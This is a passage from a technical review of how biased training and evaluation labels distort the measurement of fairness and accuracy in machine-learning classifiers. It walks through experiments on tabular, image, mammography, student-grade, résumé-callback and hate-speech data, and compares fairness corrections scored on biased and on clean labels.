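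The eight comparisons differ in much besides their proxies, so the table alone cannot establish that proxy strength explains the pattern. A better test keeps the dataset the same. Ceccon and colleagues removed features from Adult one at a time, starting with whichever was most strongly correlated with gender, and repeated the flips. The fewer proxies remained, the more slowly the gap grew with the flip rate. (Some of the deleted features probably also helped to predict income, so this test is not perfectly clean either.)

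Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) found a similar pattern earlier, in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. In eleven combinations of dataset and group, they marked 25% of the group's diseased patients as healthy, then compared ten models trained on those labels with ten trained on the originals. Proxy strength ranged from 0.64, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex in chest X-rays. They found no significant loss of accuracy where proxy strength was below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as proxy strength rose. Like Ceccon and colleagues, they tested on the original labels, and they acknowledge that some of those labels probably already reflected missed diagnoses.

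Their explanation, which *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) repeats, is that when proxies are weak, the two groups' recorded rates are averaged, as in the example of type of school, so the correctly labelled group dilutes the errors. If the groups are of equal size, a 25% flip rate in one averages to 12.5% across both, and the cut-off rises only to 57%. Dilution therefore protects the disadvantaged group when errors are few, but harms both groups when errors are many, as in COMPAS. Jones and colleagues add that an auditor who only compares groups will not notice damage that falls on both equally.

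An AUC of 0.9 is not a safe limit in general. In Ceccon and colleagues' study, the AUC on skin photographs was just below 0.9, and 20% label flips still widened the gap from 9 points to 16, a statistically significant change. The two teams grouped skin types differently, and one measured accuracy while the other measured true positive rates.

### Setting a threshold on biased validation data

Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels in the training and validation data together, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained a network to distinguish dense from non-dense breast tissue in 192,090 mammograms, which they grouped by scanner maker. A network could tell the makers apart perfectly. For one maker at a time, they relabelled as non-dense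 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two "dense" categories, where a misreading is most plausible. They then set the model's threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on the validation data, once with clean labels and once with biased ones. For comparison, they also flipped labels in a random third of the images, a "group" that no network could recognise.

The table shows the affected group's true positive rate on clean test data.

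| Group with flipped labels | Share of images | No flips | Biased training, clean validation | Biased training, biased validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

For Hologic, the biased training labels did almost no harm when the validation labels were clean. Nearly all the damage came from setting the threshold on biased validation labels. After the flips, roughly a fifth of the images labelled non-dense were actually dense. A model that recognised 90% of dense images would therefore appear to have a false positive rate of about 17%, even if it made no false positive errors. Meeting the 10% target required a threshold so high that the model missed almost half of the dense Hologic images, while its real false positive rate on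 Hologic images fell to 1.2%. The network could evidently still rank the images well, as the theory predicts when flips are spread evenly enough to preserve the order.

Clean validation labels did much less for the two small groups. All the scanners shared one threshold, and Hologic images largely determined it. The Fujifilm scores had shifted downwards, so a threshold that suited Hologic missed a quarter of the dense Fujifilm images. A developer would need a separate threshold for the small group as well as clean labels. Flipping labels in a random third of the data lowered the true positive rate by about the same amount in all three thirds, because the effect spreads when proxies are weak. Stanley and colleagues assumed the original density labels were correct and tested only one flip rate.

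### Wrong labels compared with missing people

Ceccon and colleagues tested a common explanation for unequal error rates, that the training data contain too few members of the disadvantaged group. They randomly deleted 20%, 80% or all of that group's training examples while keeping the group in the test data. Deleting 80% moved the equal opportunity gap by no more than 3 points in any of the eight comparisons, whereas flipping 80% of the group's positive labels to negative widened it by 3 to 44 points.

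Deleting the whole group mattered more in some datasets. On Adult, a model trained on no women had a gap of 21 points, the same as with 20% of labels flipped. But when unmarried people were missing from the training data, the gap narrowed from 36 points to 29. The comparison also covers only one kind of under-representation, random deletion, which leaves the remaining labels correct and the group's share of positives unchanged. Ceccon and colleagues did not test the selection bias that Blum and Stangl analysed, which removes only positives and so makes the group look less qualified.

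They also make the stronger claim that with 20% flips it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. Leaving it out narrowed the average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation. For example, the gap narrowed by 11 points with a standard deviation of 17 on Crime, and by 9 with a standard deviation of 17 on German credit. The exception was Adult by marital status, where the gap narrowed by 13 points with a standard deviation of 6, but leaving the group out had also narrowed that gap by 7 points when no labels were flipped.

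Comparing each average with its standard deviation is a strict test, because an average of ten runs is more reliable than a single run. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of ten gives a rough standard error for each average. The results for Crime and the skin photographs are about two standard errors from zero, which is borderline. But for the X-rays, leaving women out widened the gap by 3 points, which is about three standard errors from zero in the opposite direction. The claim may hold for some datasets, but these results do not support it as a general rule.

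### Biased outlines

In image segmentation, a model learns from hand-drawn masks to mark which pixels belong to an object. Annotators can bias these labels by drawing one group's outlines too tightly. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 30,000 photographs of faces. They left the men's masks unchanged and shrank some of the women's by a radius of 15 pixels. They scored predictions by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and reference masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The table gives the men's score minus the women's, in percentage points.

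| Share of women's masks shrunk | Gap on clean masks | Gap on biased masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 21.0 | 2.6 |

The jump between 50% and 75% fits the theory. A pixel in the strip that the shrinking removed almost certainly belongs to the face, so its tipping point should be near a flip rate of 50%. Past that point, the network learns the shrunken outline. Its mistakes then match the biased masks, so the measured gap falls as the true gap grows. At 50%, the biased masks distort the measured gap in the opposite direction, because many correct outlines are scored as errors.

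Biased test labels can hide the gap between the groups even better when both groups have bad labels. In a smaller test, Parikh and colleagues simulated four annotators, three of whom drew outlines too tightly to varying degrees, and assigned the tighter annotators to women more often. This altered 85% of the women's masks and 65% of the men's. The gap was 8.9 points on clean masks and 0.7 on the biased ones.

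The same study contains stronger evidence for leaving a mislabelled group out of training. With half of the women's masks shrunk, a network trained on 8,000 photographs of both sexes scored 86.4% on women, while a network trained only on the 2,949 photographs of men scored 95.8% on women. Parikh and colleagues ran each setting once, but a 9-point difference is unlikely to be chance. The result probably depends on the task. Finding the outline of a face is much the same for men and women, but predicting income from a census form is not, which may be why removing women from Adult did harm even when no labels were changed.

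Parikh and colleagues also examined how biased masks change the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it uses to summarise each photograph. They had not trained the network to recognise sex, but as the share of shrunken masks rose from 0% to 100%, the distance between the average representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. Even without any bias, a simple classifier could predict sex from the representation almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), so the bias made existing information more prominent. They also tested microscope images of cells, tinting some to create an artificial group. They call these results consistent with those from the photographs, but the numbers are less clear. All three of their measures of separation were lower at 75% bias than at none, and rose above the starting level only at 100%.

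Jones and colleagues froze their trained classifiers and retrained only the last layer to predict the patient's group. Among classifiers trained on biased labels, those whose images revealed more about the group also stored more information about it. Classifiers trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship. This suggests that classifiers learn group membership because it helps them predict biased labels.

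### Random and systematic errors in neural networks

Parikh and colleagues cite an earlier finding that segmentation networks tolerate random label errors but not consistent ones. In that study, *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) distorted the outlines of brain tumours in MRI scans and trained four kinds of network on them. Their data had no demographic groups. Even unrealistically large random warping of each outline reduced the networks' scores by only 4% to 6%. Moving every outline by the same five pixels reduced scores by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift reduced them by about 53% in three of the networks and 27% in the fourth.

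They also cut away half of each tumour on average. Always removing the left half lowered scores by 5% to 8%. Removing a rectangle of random size and position had no measurable effect.

The design exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Vorontsov and Kadoury drew a new random error each time a scan was used in training, so the errors could cancel out, whereas a real annotator's mistake stays the same throughout. In a separate test, they fixed the errors in advance by giving a percentage of the scans outlines from other scans. This lowered scores far more than discarding those scans would have. Random errors can therefore also harm a network's performance if they are large enough and never change.

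### Language models

All these experiments use models that classify table rows or process images. No published study seems to have fine-tuned a language model on hiring decisions with some of one group's labels flipped and then scored it on the original decisions. The nearest recent evidence is *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), an audit of 29 already trained models. Models trained only on naturally occurring text showed small demographic effects in their hiring decisions. Models trained further on curated examples of desirable behaviour were far more sensitive to demographic identity. They penalised disabled candidates but favoured female and Black ones, which is not what simply copying past discrimination against women and Black applicants would produce. The audit changed no training labels, so it cannot show whether errors in past decisions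 contributed to any of these effects.

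## Experiments that score the same models on biased and on clean labels

Testing on clean labels shows how much harm biased training data does, but a developer who has no clean labels needs to know whether the biased scores at least rank the candidate models correctly. To check this, researchers have to score the same models on both the biased and the clean labels. Wick and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration in 2019.

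The experiments used simulated data, in which the clean labels had no connection to group membership, and COMPAS data. For COMPAS, the records of who reoffended within two years were treated as clean labels, and label bias was injected at controlled rates. Some defendants were also removed from the COMPAS test data so that both groups had the same share of clean positives. Every result is an average over ten simulated datasets or ten random splits of COMPAS.

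An ordinary classifier learned from the biased labels. Three others also learned from them but aimed for demographic parity as well. One used reweighing, which gives extra weight to examples whose combination of group and label is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated. The other two added a training penalty equal to the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. One computed this penalty on the training data, and the other used a large pool of unlabelled examples, which was possible because the penalty doesn't depend on labels.

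Wick and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The classifiers closest to parity sometimes scored lower than the ordinary one on the biased labels, but they scored higher on the clean labels, by a margin that grew with the amount of label bias.

A model's errors raise its score on biased test labels only when those labels contain the same errors. In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and also removed positives of the disadvantaged group from the training data, but not from the test data. The classifier with the penalty on unlabelled examples then beat the ordinary one on both the biased and the clean labels, because the ordinary classifier had learned some errors that the biased test labels did not contain. Reweighing and the penalty on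 training data did badly. They enforced parity on a distorted sample, overcompensated, and favoured the disadvantaged group.

### When the groups really differ

The two groups in COMPAS have different shares of clean positives unless researchers remove defendants to equalize them. When Wick and colleagues left the test data unchanged, the parity methods lowered F1 even on the clean labels until the injected bias was large, and then raised it.

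The invented firm shows why there is a crossover. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 men are qualified but only 300 of its 1,000 women. Any rule that accepts equal numbers of men and women makes at least 100 mistakes, by turning away qualified men, accepting unqualified women or some of both. A rule that copies the firm's past decisions makes 300ν mistakes at flip rate ν, one for each qualified woman the firm rejected. The copy is therefore more accurate on clean labels than the best parity rule when the flip rate is below one third. If 400 women are qualified, the best parity rule makes no mistakes, so it is more accurate than the copy at any flip rate above zero.

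### A reversal in numbers

Wick and colleagues present their results as graphs. *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi, 2023) gives exact figures for four models, averaged over ten runs on simulated data with ten features. One model learned from clean labels, which a real developer in this position would not have. The other three learned from biased labels: one without correction, one required to have equal error rates across groups, and one using Jiang and Nachum's method of reweighting the training examples.

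| Model | Accuracy, biased labels | Accuracy, clean labels | Gap in true positive rates, biased labels | Gap in true positive rates, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean labels | 61.3% | 72.1% | 4.1 points | 19.7 points |
| Trained on biased labels | 64.2% | 60.6% | 44.5 points | 49.4 points |
| Biased labels, equal error rates required | 63.5% | 66.2% | 9.0 points | 9.4 points |
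| Biased labels, reweighted | 62.4% | 60.2% | 2.0 points | 5.2 points |

The model with the highest accuracy on clean labels has the lowest on biased labels. A developer choosing only among the three models trained on biased labels, based on their accuracy on biased labels, would pick the uncorrected one. On biased labels, it is less than a point more accurate than the model with equal error rates, but on clean labels it is almost six points less accurate.

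In the last row, reweighting cut the true gap between the groups from 49 points to 5 but did not change accuracy on clean labels, so a model can become much fairer without becoming more accurate.

### Eight corrections on student records

Legast and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, using real student results. They chose data in which the groups were already treated nearly alike, so that the original labels could plausibly serve as clean. The positive label was a pass, and male students were the group they penalised.

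| Dataset | Students | Male | Pass rate | Male minus female pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School course in Portuguese | 649 | 40.9% | 84.6% | −5.7 points |
| The same, with some passing girls removed | 532 | 50% | 81.2% | 0 |
| Online science and technology course | 7,040 | 81.7% | 48.2% | −2.5 points |
| Online social science course | 7,632 | 11.6% | 48.7% | −2.6 points |

To bias the labels, they deducted points from every male student's score, added a little random noise to all scores, and applied the pass mark again. At an intensity of 0.3, the deduction is 0.3 times half the range of scores. On a scale from 0 to 20 that is 3 points, so a boy who earned 12 is recorded as a 9 and fails if the pass mark is 10. Borderline boys fail first, and the strongest fail only when the deduction is severe, which is probably closer to how a prejudiced examiner behaves than flipping labels at random.

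For each of ten intensities, they trained a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), both without correction and with each of eight corrections. They split the data into ten parts, used each in turn as the test set, and scored every model against both the biased and the original labels of the same students. Their main results come from the random forest, which was the most accurate and stable of the three.

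The reversal is clearest in the science and technology course. Two versions of reject-option classification did best there on clean labels but scored poorly on both accuracy and fairness on the biased labels. The method changes predictions the model is unsure about in favour of the penalised group, turning doubtful male fails into passes and doubtful female passes into fails. One version aims for demographic parity and the other for equal true positive rates.

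Three other corrections looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the clean ones: massaging, deleting the group column, and randomly changing some predictions until the groups' error rates match on the records. The third fails because it matches error rates against the biased labels. The other two failures depend more on the size of the penalised group than on the methods.

Massaging swaps labels in pairs, one promotion for each demotion, so the total number of passes in the training data stays at its biased level. Suppose the penalty cuts the men's recorded pass rate to 20% and leaves the women's at 50%. In a course that is 81.7% male, massaging then gives both sexes a pass rate of about 25%, when the true rate is 48%, so about half of the students who deserve a pass fail. Reject-option classification doesn't have to match each promotion with a demotion. With more than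 four men to every woman, it can promote many more students than it demotes.

Deleting the group column spreads the penalty over everyone, as weak proxies do. The formula for diluted flips predicts that if half of the men's passes became fails at random, the common cut-off would rise to 85% in this course but only to 53% in the social science course, where few students are male. The real penalty was not random, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect. Legast and colleagues found that deleting the column was often among the best corrections, and that it reduced accuracy only where the bias affected most of the dataset.

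Despite the reversal, Legast and colleagues rated both massaging and deleting the column as helpful against label bias across the datasets, although massaging's effect on accuracy was moderate at best. They also rated every correction on two kinds of selection bias. In "self-selection", weaker male students are more likely to be missing from the data. In "malicious selection", someone has removed male students who passed and female students who failed.

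| Correction | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helps | Nearly restores the clean result | Nearly restores the clean result |
| Massaging | Helps | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Deleting the group column | Helps | Nearly restores the clean result | Nearly restores the clean result |
| Matching error rates | No help | No help | No help |
| Matching error rates, calibrated version | No help | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
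| Reject option, parity | Nearly restores the clean result | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, true positive rates | Varies | Varies | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, average error rates | Varies | Varies | No help |

The best correction for label bias does harm when the labels are correct but the sample is biased, because every label or prediction it changes may have been correct. The methods that recovered the clean labels under label bias looked bad when scored on the recorded labels, while the best methods under selection bias were those whose recorded accuracy and parity stayed closest to the uncorrected model's. A developer who sees recorded accuracy fall after a correction therefore can't tell whether the correction helped without already knowing which kind of bias the data has.

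Selection bias affected uncorrected models much less than label bias did. Deleting male students' records at random had almost no effect in the two large courses, as Ceccon and colleagues also found on other data. When the features were informative, the more selective deletions also had little effect there, except at extreme levels. When Legast and colleagues removed the data on students' online activity and kept only nine background features, both kinds of selective deletion made the models clearly less fair.

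### A small group hides the harm

In the social science course, label bias barely changed the overall scores, although the measures that compare the groups clearly showed the damage. Men are 11.6% of the students and about 46% of them deserve to pass, so a model that wrongly failed every man who deserved to pass, and made no other new mistakes, would lose only 5.4 points of overall accuracy. In the science and technology course, wrongly failing all such men would lower it by 39 points.

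Even with clean test data, a developer who looks only at overall accuracy could miss the harm to a small group. Legast and colleagues expect group size to matter less when label bias also favours the other group, which would put wrong labels on the majority as well.

### What happens to fairness measures

As expected, demographic parity was identical on both sets of labels. So was a consistency measure that checks whether each student receives the same prediction as the five most similar students. Accuracy and equalized odds both changed. Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and Legast and colleagues report the larger gap. When a biased label records a man who deserved a pass as a fail, he is counted in the false positive rate instead of the true positive rate.

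The distortion can run in either direction. All four models in Anchlia and Choi's table look fairer on the biased labels than they are, by amounts that range from 0.4 points to almost 16. But they also construct an example in which a classifier with equal true positive rates looks unfair. It finds 30 of the 40 true positives in each group, a rate of 75%. After errors that vary with both group and features, the records show 35 of 55 in one group (64%) and 20 of 40 in the other (50%). (They describe this classifier as satisfying equalized odds in full, but by their own counts its false positive rates on the clean labels are 67% and 17%.)

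An auditor therefore can't correct for label bias by assuming that the true gap is always larger than the measured one. The auditor could measure parity instead, which label bias doesn't affect, but the score can be zero even when both sexes pass at half the proper rate, as can happen with massaging in the science and technology course.

### Choosing settings on biased validation data

Developers use validation data more often to choose settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, than to compare fairness methods. No one appears to have published a direct test of how label bias affects the choice of settings. Such a test would tune the same models once on validation labels with group-dependent errors and once on clean ones, then compare the selected models. Stanley and colleagues' mammogram study comes closest, but it tuned only a threshold.

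Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, injected group-dependent label errors into nine public datasets, applied six methods for repairing training labels, and tested the resulting models on both the noisy and the original labels. The methods ranked in much the same order on both sets of labels. One gave the best balance of performance and fairness on both, and another was the fairest on both but lost predictive performance.

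Two features of the design made a reversal less likely. First, they measured performance by AUC, which here depends only on how well a model ranks positives above negatives, and evenly spread label flips preserve the ranking within each group. Second, they chose the "group" and the positive class arbitrarily in ordinary datasets, so the errors need not resemble discrimination. Still, the result counts against assuming that biased labels always distort a comparison.

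Work on other kinds of label noise gives mixed results. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) used noisy labels to pick a model from each of 18 collections. This always lowered accuracy, by 1 point in the mildest case and 16 in the worst. *crowd-hpo* (2025) reviews research on tuning with noisy labels. It cites the proof by Chen and colleagues in favour of noisy validation, but adds that problems remain in practice when the noise is systematic or there are too few data to average it out.

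Whether noisy labels select a good model also depends on which models are being compared. Toner and Storkey found that using noisy labels to choose a decision tree's depth gave a poor result, but using them on the same dataset to choose when to stop training a neural network gave a nearly correct one. They also prove that, when noise is symmetric but more common for some inputs than others, ranking models by their scores on noisy labels gives the correct order if the models' predictions are uncorrelated with the noise and the noise leaves the most likely class unchanged. Models trained on the same errors are unlikely to make predictions that are uncorrelated with them, and this seems especially unlikely when some candidates have removed the bias and others have kept it.

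Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proposes choosing the model whose predictions change least when it is trained on a fresh sample, rather than scoring models against labels. Across 15 datasets with noisy labels, the gap to the best available model was 60% smaller for models chosen this way than for those chosen on a held-out set. The method works because random errors differ from sample to sample. Discriminatory errors recur in every sample, so a model that learns them can still be perfectly stable. Nikolaou lists asymmetric noise among the cases where the method fails, and on detecting it switches to validation scores corrected for the noise.

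### Is there a trade-off between fairness and accuracy?

Most research on fair machine learning has treated fairness as reducing accuracy. A fairness rule leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, and the best of these can't be more accurate than the best of them all. This is true for the labels used to decide which classifier is best, but it need not be true for a second set of labels that the classifier never saw. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) observes that critics have examined the definitions of fairness closely but have paid much less attention to accuracy, which usually means agreement with the known labels.

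Legast and colleagues found that several corrections improved both fairness and accuracy when scored on clean labels. Parity and equalized odds, which often conflict on biased records, also improved together. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) reports a similar reversal using labels from real people.

Wick and colleagues anticipate the objection that their experiments assume their conclusion. If the clean labels give both groups equal rates and the bias drives the rates apart, pushing them back together seems bound to help. They reply that a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies parity, so enforcing parity can improve scores on clean labels but is not guaranteed to.

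Other experiments support them. In simulations for *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fairness-aware model did worse than an ordinary one on biased labels and about equally well on clean ones, while discriminating much less. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) added bias to the labels and found that two standard fairness methods were fairer than methods designed for noisy labels but had lower F1 scores. The paper attributes the lower scores to the fairness methods changing the outcomes of the wrong people. Equal acceptance rates determine how many members of each group a model accepts, but accuracy depends on which members it accepts.

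The more serious reply concerns the assumption of equal base rates. Legast and colleagues picked datasets that nearly satisfy it, and left the original Portuguese course out of their comparison of corrections because its gap of 5.7 points was too large. Wick and colleagues say that their conclusions do not apply where the assumption fails, and that practitioners must judge this case by case. In their own COMPAS results, at low levels of label bias, the parity methods gained accuracy on clean labels if the test data had equal reoffending rates and lost it if the data kept the recorded rates.

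## Studies of human judgements that have a second, less biased label

A field experiment can make the equal-base-rates assumption true by design. Researchers send employers fictitious résumés that are alike except for one attribute, such as age, so a consistent difference in callbacks has to come from the employers. In an experiment published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in eleven US cities. The fictitious applicants had comparable skills and were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. The callback rate was 18% lower for the middle group and 35% lower for the oldest group than for the youngest.

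Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, trained classifiers on these callbacks, as a firm might to automate its decisions. After they merged the two older groups, the callback rates were 19% for young applicants and 14% for older ones. If the rate for young applicants is the fair one, the difference is equivalent to a flip rate of about 25%, similar to the rates researchers inject in many experiments.

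In the preprint by Sariola and colleagues, the classifiers' inputs included the applicant's age group, the type of job, college attendance, typing speed, typing errors and knowledge of Spanish. Each classifier could call back 16% of applicants, the overall rate in the data. The researchers measured discrimination as the young applicants' false positive rate minus the older applicants' rate. A positive gap means that, among people with no callback on record, the classifier favours the young. A random forest trained on the unaltered callbacks had a gap of 3.8 percentage points, so it had learned the employers' preference.

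Next they tried a common correction, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. The new classifier had a gap of −3.1 points when scored against the recorded callbacks, so it seemed to favour older applicants. But employers had discriminated by age when they made those callbacks, so Sariola and colleagues also scored the classifier against repaired labels.

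### Repairing the labels

A repair has to settle how many labels to change and which ones. The design of the field experiment helps with the number, because equally good résumés should receive callbacks at equal rates. To choose the labels, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances, a quantity known as the individual treatment effect. Their procedure has five steps:

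1. Train a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the age group.
2. Use the forest to predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a young applicant and once as an older one. The difference is the estimated effect of being young.
3. Among young applicants with a callback, find the one with the largest estimated effect and change the label to "no callback".
4. Among older applicants without a callback, find the one whose age seems to have mattered most and change the label to "callback".
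5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two groups have equal callback rates.

This is a form of massaging in which the estimated effect of age decides which labels change. (The printed algorithm picks the older applicant with the smallest effect in step 4, which contradicts the paper's own explanation and would help the people whose age mattered least. It may be a misprint.)

The table shows the random forest's gap in false positive rates, in percentage points. For the last column, Sariola and colleagues roughly doubled the discrimination by deleting older applicants who had received callbacks.

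| Training data | Test labels | Gap, original discrimination | Gap, doubled discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rates equalized by deletion | Recorded | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Callback rates equalized by deletion | Repaired | +4.2 | +13.3 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | +1.7 | +4.9 |

The classifier that seemed to favour older applicants discriminated against them when measured on the repaired labels. A neural network trained on the equalized data had a gap of 9.5 points on the repaired labels. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points and lowered AUC by about one point, or about two points when discrimination was doubled.

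An invented example in the paper shows how repairing labels can widen the gap in false positive rates. Among applicants with no callback on record, a classifier accepts 30 of 100 young people and 20 of 100 older people, a gap of 10 points. The repair then removes callbacks from 20 young applicants and gives callbacks to 20 older ones. The classifier had accepted 15 people in each of these sets, so the false positive rates become 45 out of 120 for young applicants and 5 out of 80 for older ones, and the gap grows to 31 points. The theory of random flips predicts the same distortion of false positive rates.

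### How far to trust the repaired labels

The same procedure produced the training labels for the winning method and the test labels used to evaluate it. If the random forest wrongly estimated that age matters most for applicants who speak Spanish, the repair would change labels among Spanish speakers in both sets. A classifier trained on the training set would then do well on the test set despite the error.

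Such mistakes are likely, because callbacks in these data are very hard to predict. The AUC was about 0.58 for the random forest and 0.59 for the neural network, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both models were about 78% accurate, while a rule that rejected everyone would have been 84% accurate. The experiment establishes the average effect of age well, but the forest predicts so poorly that it gives only weak evidence about which individuals were affected.

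The number of changes also depends on an assumption about how employers discriminated. Based on the published counts, about 408 swaps would equalize the callback rates, which changes 2% of all labels. Swapping keeps the total number of callbacks fixed, which assumes that each older applicant who lost a callback lost it to a young one. If employers treated young applicants fairly but overlooked older ones, the right correction would give callbacks to about 1,190 older applicants and take none away.

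Those 408 swaps are also too few to explain the reported change in the gap from −3.1 to +4.2, a move of 7.3 points. If a classifier's predictions stay the same, the swaps can move the gap by at most 5.5 points, even if the classifier accepted every applicant whose label changed. A move of that size could change the gap's sign, but the published description does not account for the full 7.3 points.

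Comparing acceptance rates is a simpler check that needs no repaired labels. Because the résumés differ only by age, a classifier that ignores age should accept young and older applicants at nearly the same rate. Demographic parity is usually a crude measure, but here it tests for discrimination directly. Sariola and colleagues focused on false positive rates instead. They also did not report how the uncorrected classifier scored on the repaired labels, which would have shown whether equalizing the callback rates reduced discrimination.

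They then imitated ordinary hiring records, in which age and skills are related, by deleting résumés until 90% of young applicants and only 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. For the neural network trained on equalized data, the gap after these deletions was −11 points on recorded labels and +27 on repaired ones. This contrast is hard to interpret because the repair still imposed equal callback rates, which were no longer the fair result. Employers in the experiment called back Spanish speakers more often, so after the deletions the young applicants were better qualified on average.

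Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know each applicant's true quality, that their repair could introduce new biases, and that they used a single dataset. Their firmest result is that classifiers trained on real callbacks learned the age discrimination in those callbacks. The change of sign is less certain because it depends on labels that nobody can check.

### Real grades and guessed grades

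Exam results are a better second label because researchers don't have to estimate them. In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, Lenders and Calders (2023) asked people to guess Portuguese high-school students' exam results from their records. They wanted an alternative to simulated label bias, which can resemble whatever form of discrimination a method's developers had in mind.

*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) gives the details of the study, which covers 428 boys and 428 girls. Each of 107 volunteers read short profiles of four boys and four girls, with details such as study time and alcohol consumption, then ranked the students by expected performance and predicted their grades. In a pilot study, people had predicted lower grades for some profiles when the same student had a boy's name. Lenders and Calders also encouraged this stereotype in part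 of the main study, for example by first showing volunteers two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one, so the volunteers' bias was partly induced.

To turn the rankings into labels, they marked the top two students in each set of eight as passing and the bottom two as failing. The middle four kept their real results.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 346 of 428 (81%) | 361 of 428 (84%) |
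| Marked as passing on the biased labels | 248 of 428 (58%) | 324 of 428 (76%) |
| Passed, but marked as failing | 105 of 346 (30%) | 54 of 361 (15%) |
| Failed, but marked as passing | 7 of 82 (9%) | 17 of 67 (25%) |

The guesses widened the gap in pass rates from about 3.5 points to almost 18. They also harmed girls, whose flip rate was half that of boys. Part of this harm comes from the method, which marks at least two of every eight students as failing, although on average only 1.4 had failed. This rule is the same for both sexes, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

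The errors were related to students' habits as well as their sex. Of the 159 students wrongly marked as failing, 94 had reported less than two hours of study time. Within that low-study group, the volunteers' rankings wrongly failed a similar share of boys (36%) and girls (32%). Boys were wrongly failed more often overall largely because the group included 184 boys and only 88 girls. Among students who drank heavily, the share wrongly failed was slightly higher for girls than for boys. Study time and drinking could therefore act as proxies for sex and account for much of this bias. Not all of the bias is clearly discrimination, since the volunteers may simply have overestimated how much study time matters.

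Lenders and Calders trained models on the biased labels with four fairness methods and scored them on both sets of labels. On the biased labels, two methods seemed to work well: massaging, and exponentiated gradient reduction, which repeatedly changes the weight given to different errors during training until the groups' rates of positive predictions are close. On the real results, both methods made the pass rates of boys and girls more equal but lowered accuracy, because they passed the wrong students. Lenders calls this "window dressing". Situation testing, which looks for students who were treated worse than similar students of the other sex and corrects their labels, did better, especially with logistic regression. The thesis reports these results as a graph, and its text is inconsistent about accuracy. One sentence ranks the uncorrected model last, but another ranks massaging and reduction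 below it.

Defrance and colleagues used the same student data in ABCFair, their benchmark of ten fairness methods. They trained neural networks on the biased labels, with sex and parents' education as the protected attributes, and varied how strongly each method enforced fairness. The networks showed the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy when tested against the biased labels, but accuracy rose with fairness when they were tested against the real exam results. Methods with a better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the real results.

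The two studies agree that biased labels can mislead a developer who compares methods, but they disagree about whether fairness methods improve accuracy on the real results. They have only one method in common, exponentiated gradient reduction. Lenders's study used default settings, whereas Defrance and colleagues tried several strengths and averaged over five random splits of the data. The dataset is also small enough that chance could decide close comparisons. With 856 students, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The reversal fits the experiments with injected bias, but it comes from one group of students and one set of guesses.

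The exam results aren't entirely clean either, because they record what students achieved, and some families could pay for private lessons. Lenders accepts them as fair between the sexes because everyone sat the exam, teachers usually grade by set criteria, and the two sexes had similar pass rates.

### Dialect in hate-speech labels

Developers usually train classifiers for abusive posts on examples labelled by large numbers of online workers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets of this kind were correlated with markers of African American English, a variety of English common among African Americans. Classifiers trained on the data learned this association and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as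 African American.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same direction of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, all of which tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English than for tweets in Standard American English. The "positive" label here harms the person who receives it, so label bias adds positives to the disadvantaged group instead of removing them.

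The tweets may differ in content as well as dialect, so different rates alone do not prove that the labels are wrong. Sap and colleagues therefore made some annotators explicitly aware that a tweet was in African American English, and these annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that some of the labels given without this information came from misreading the dialect.

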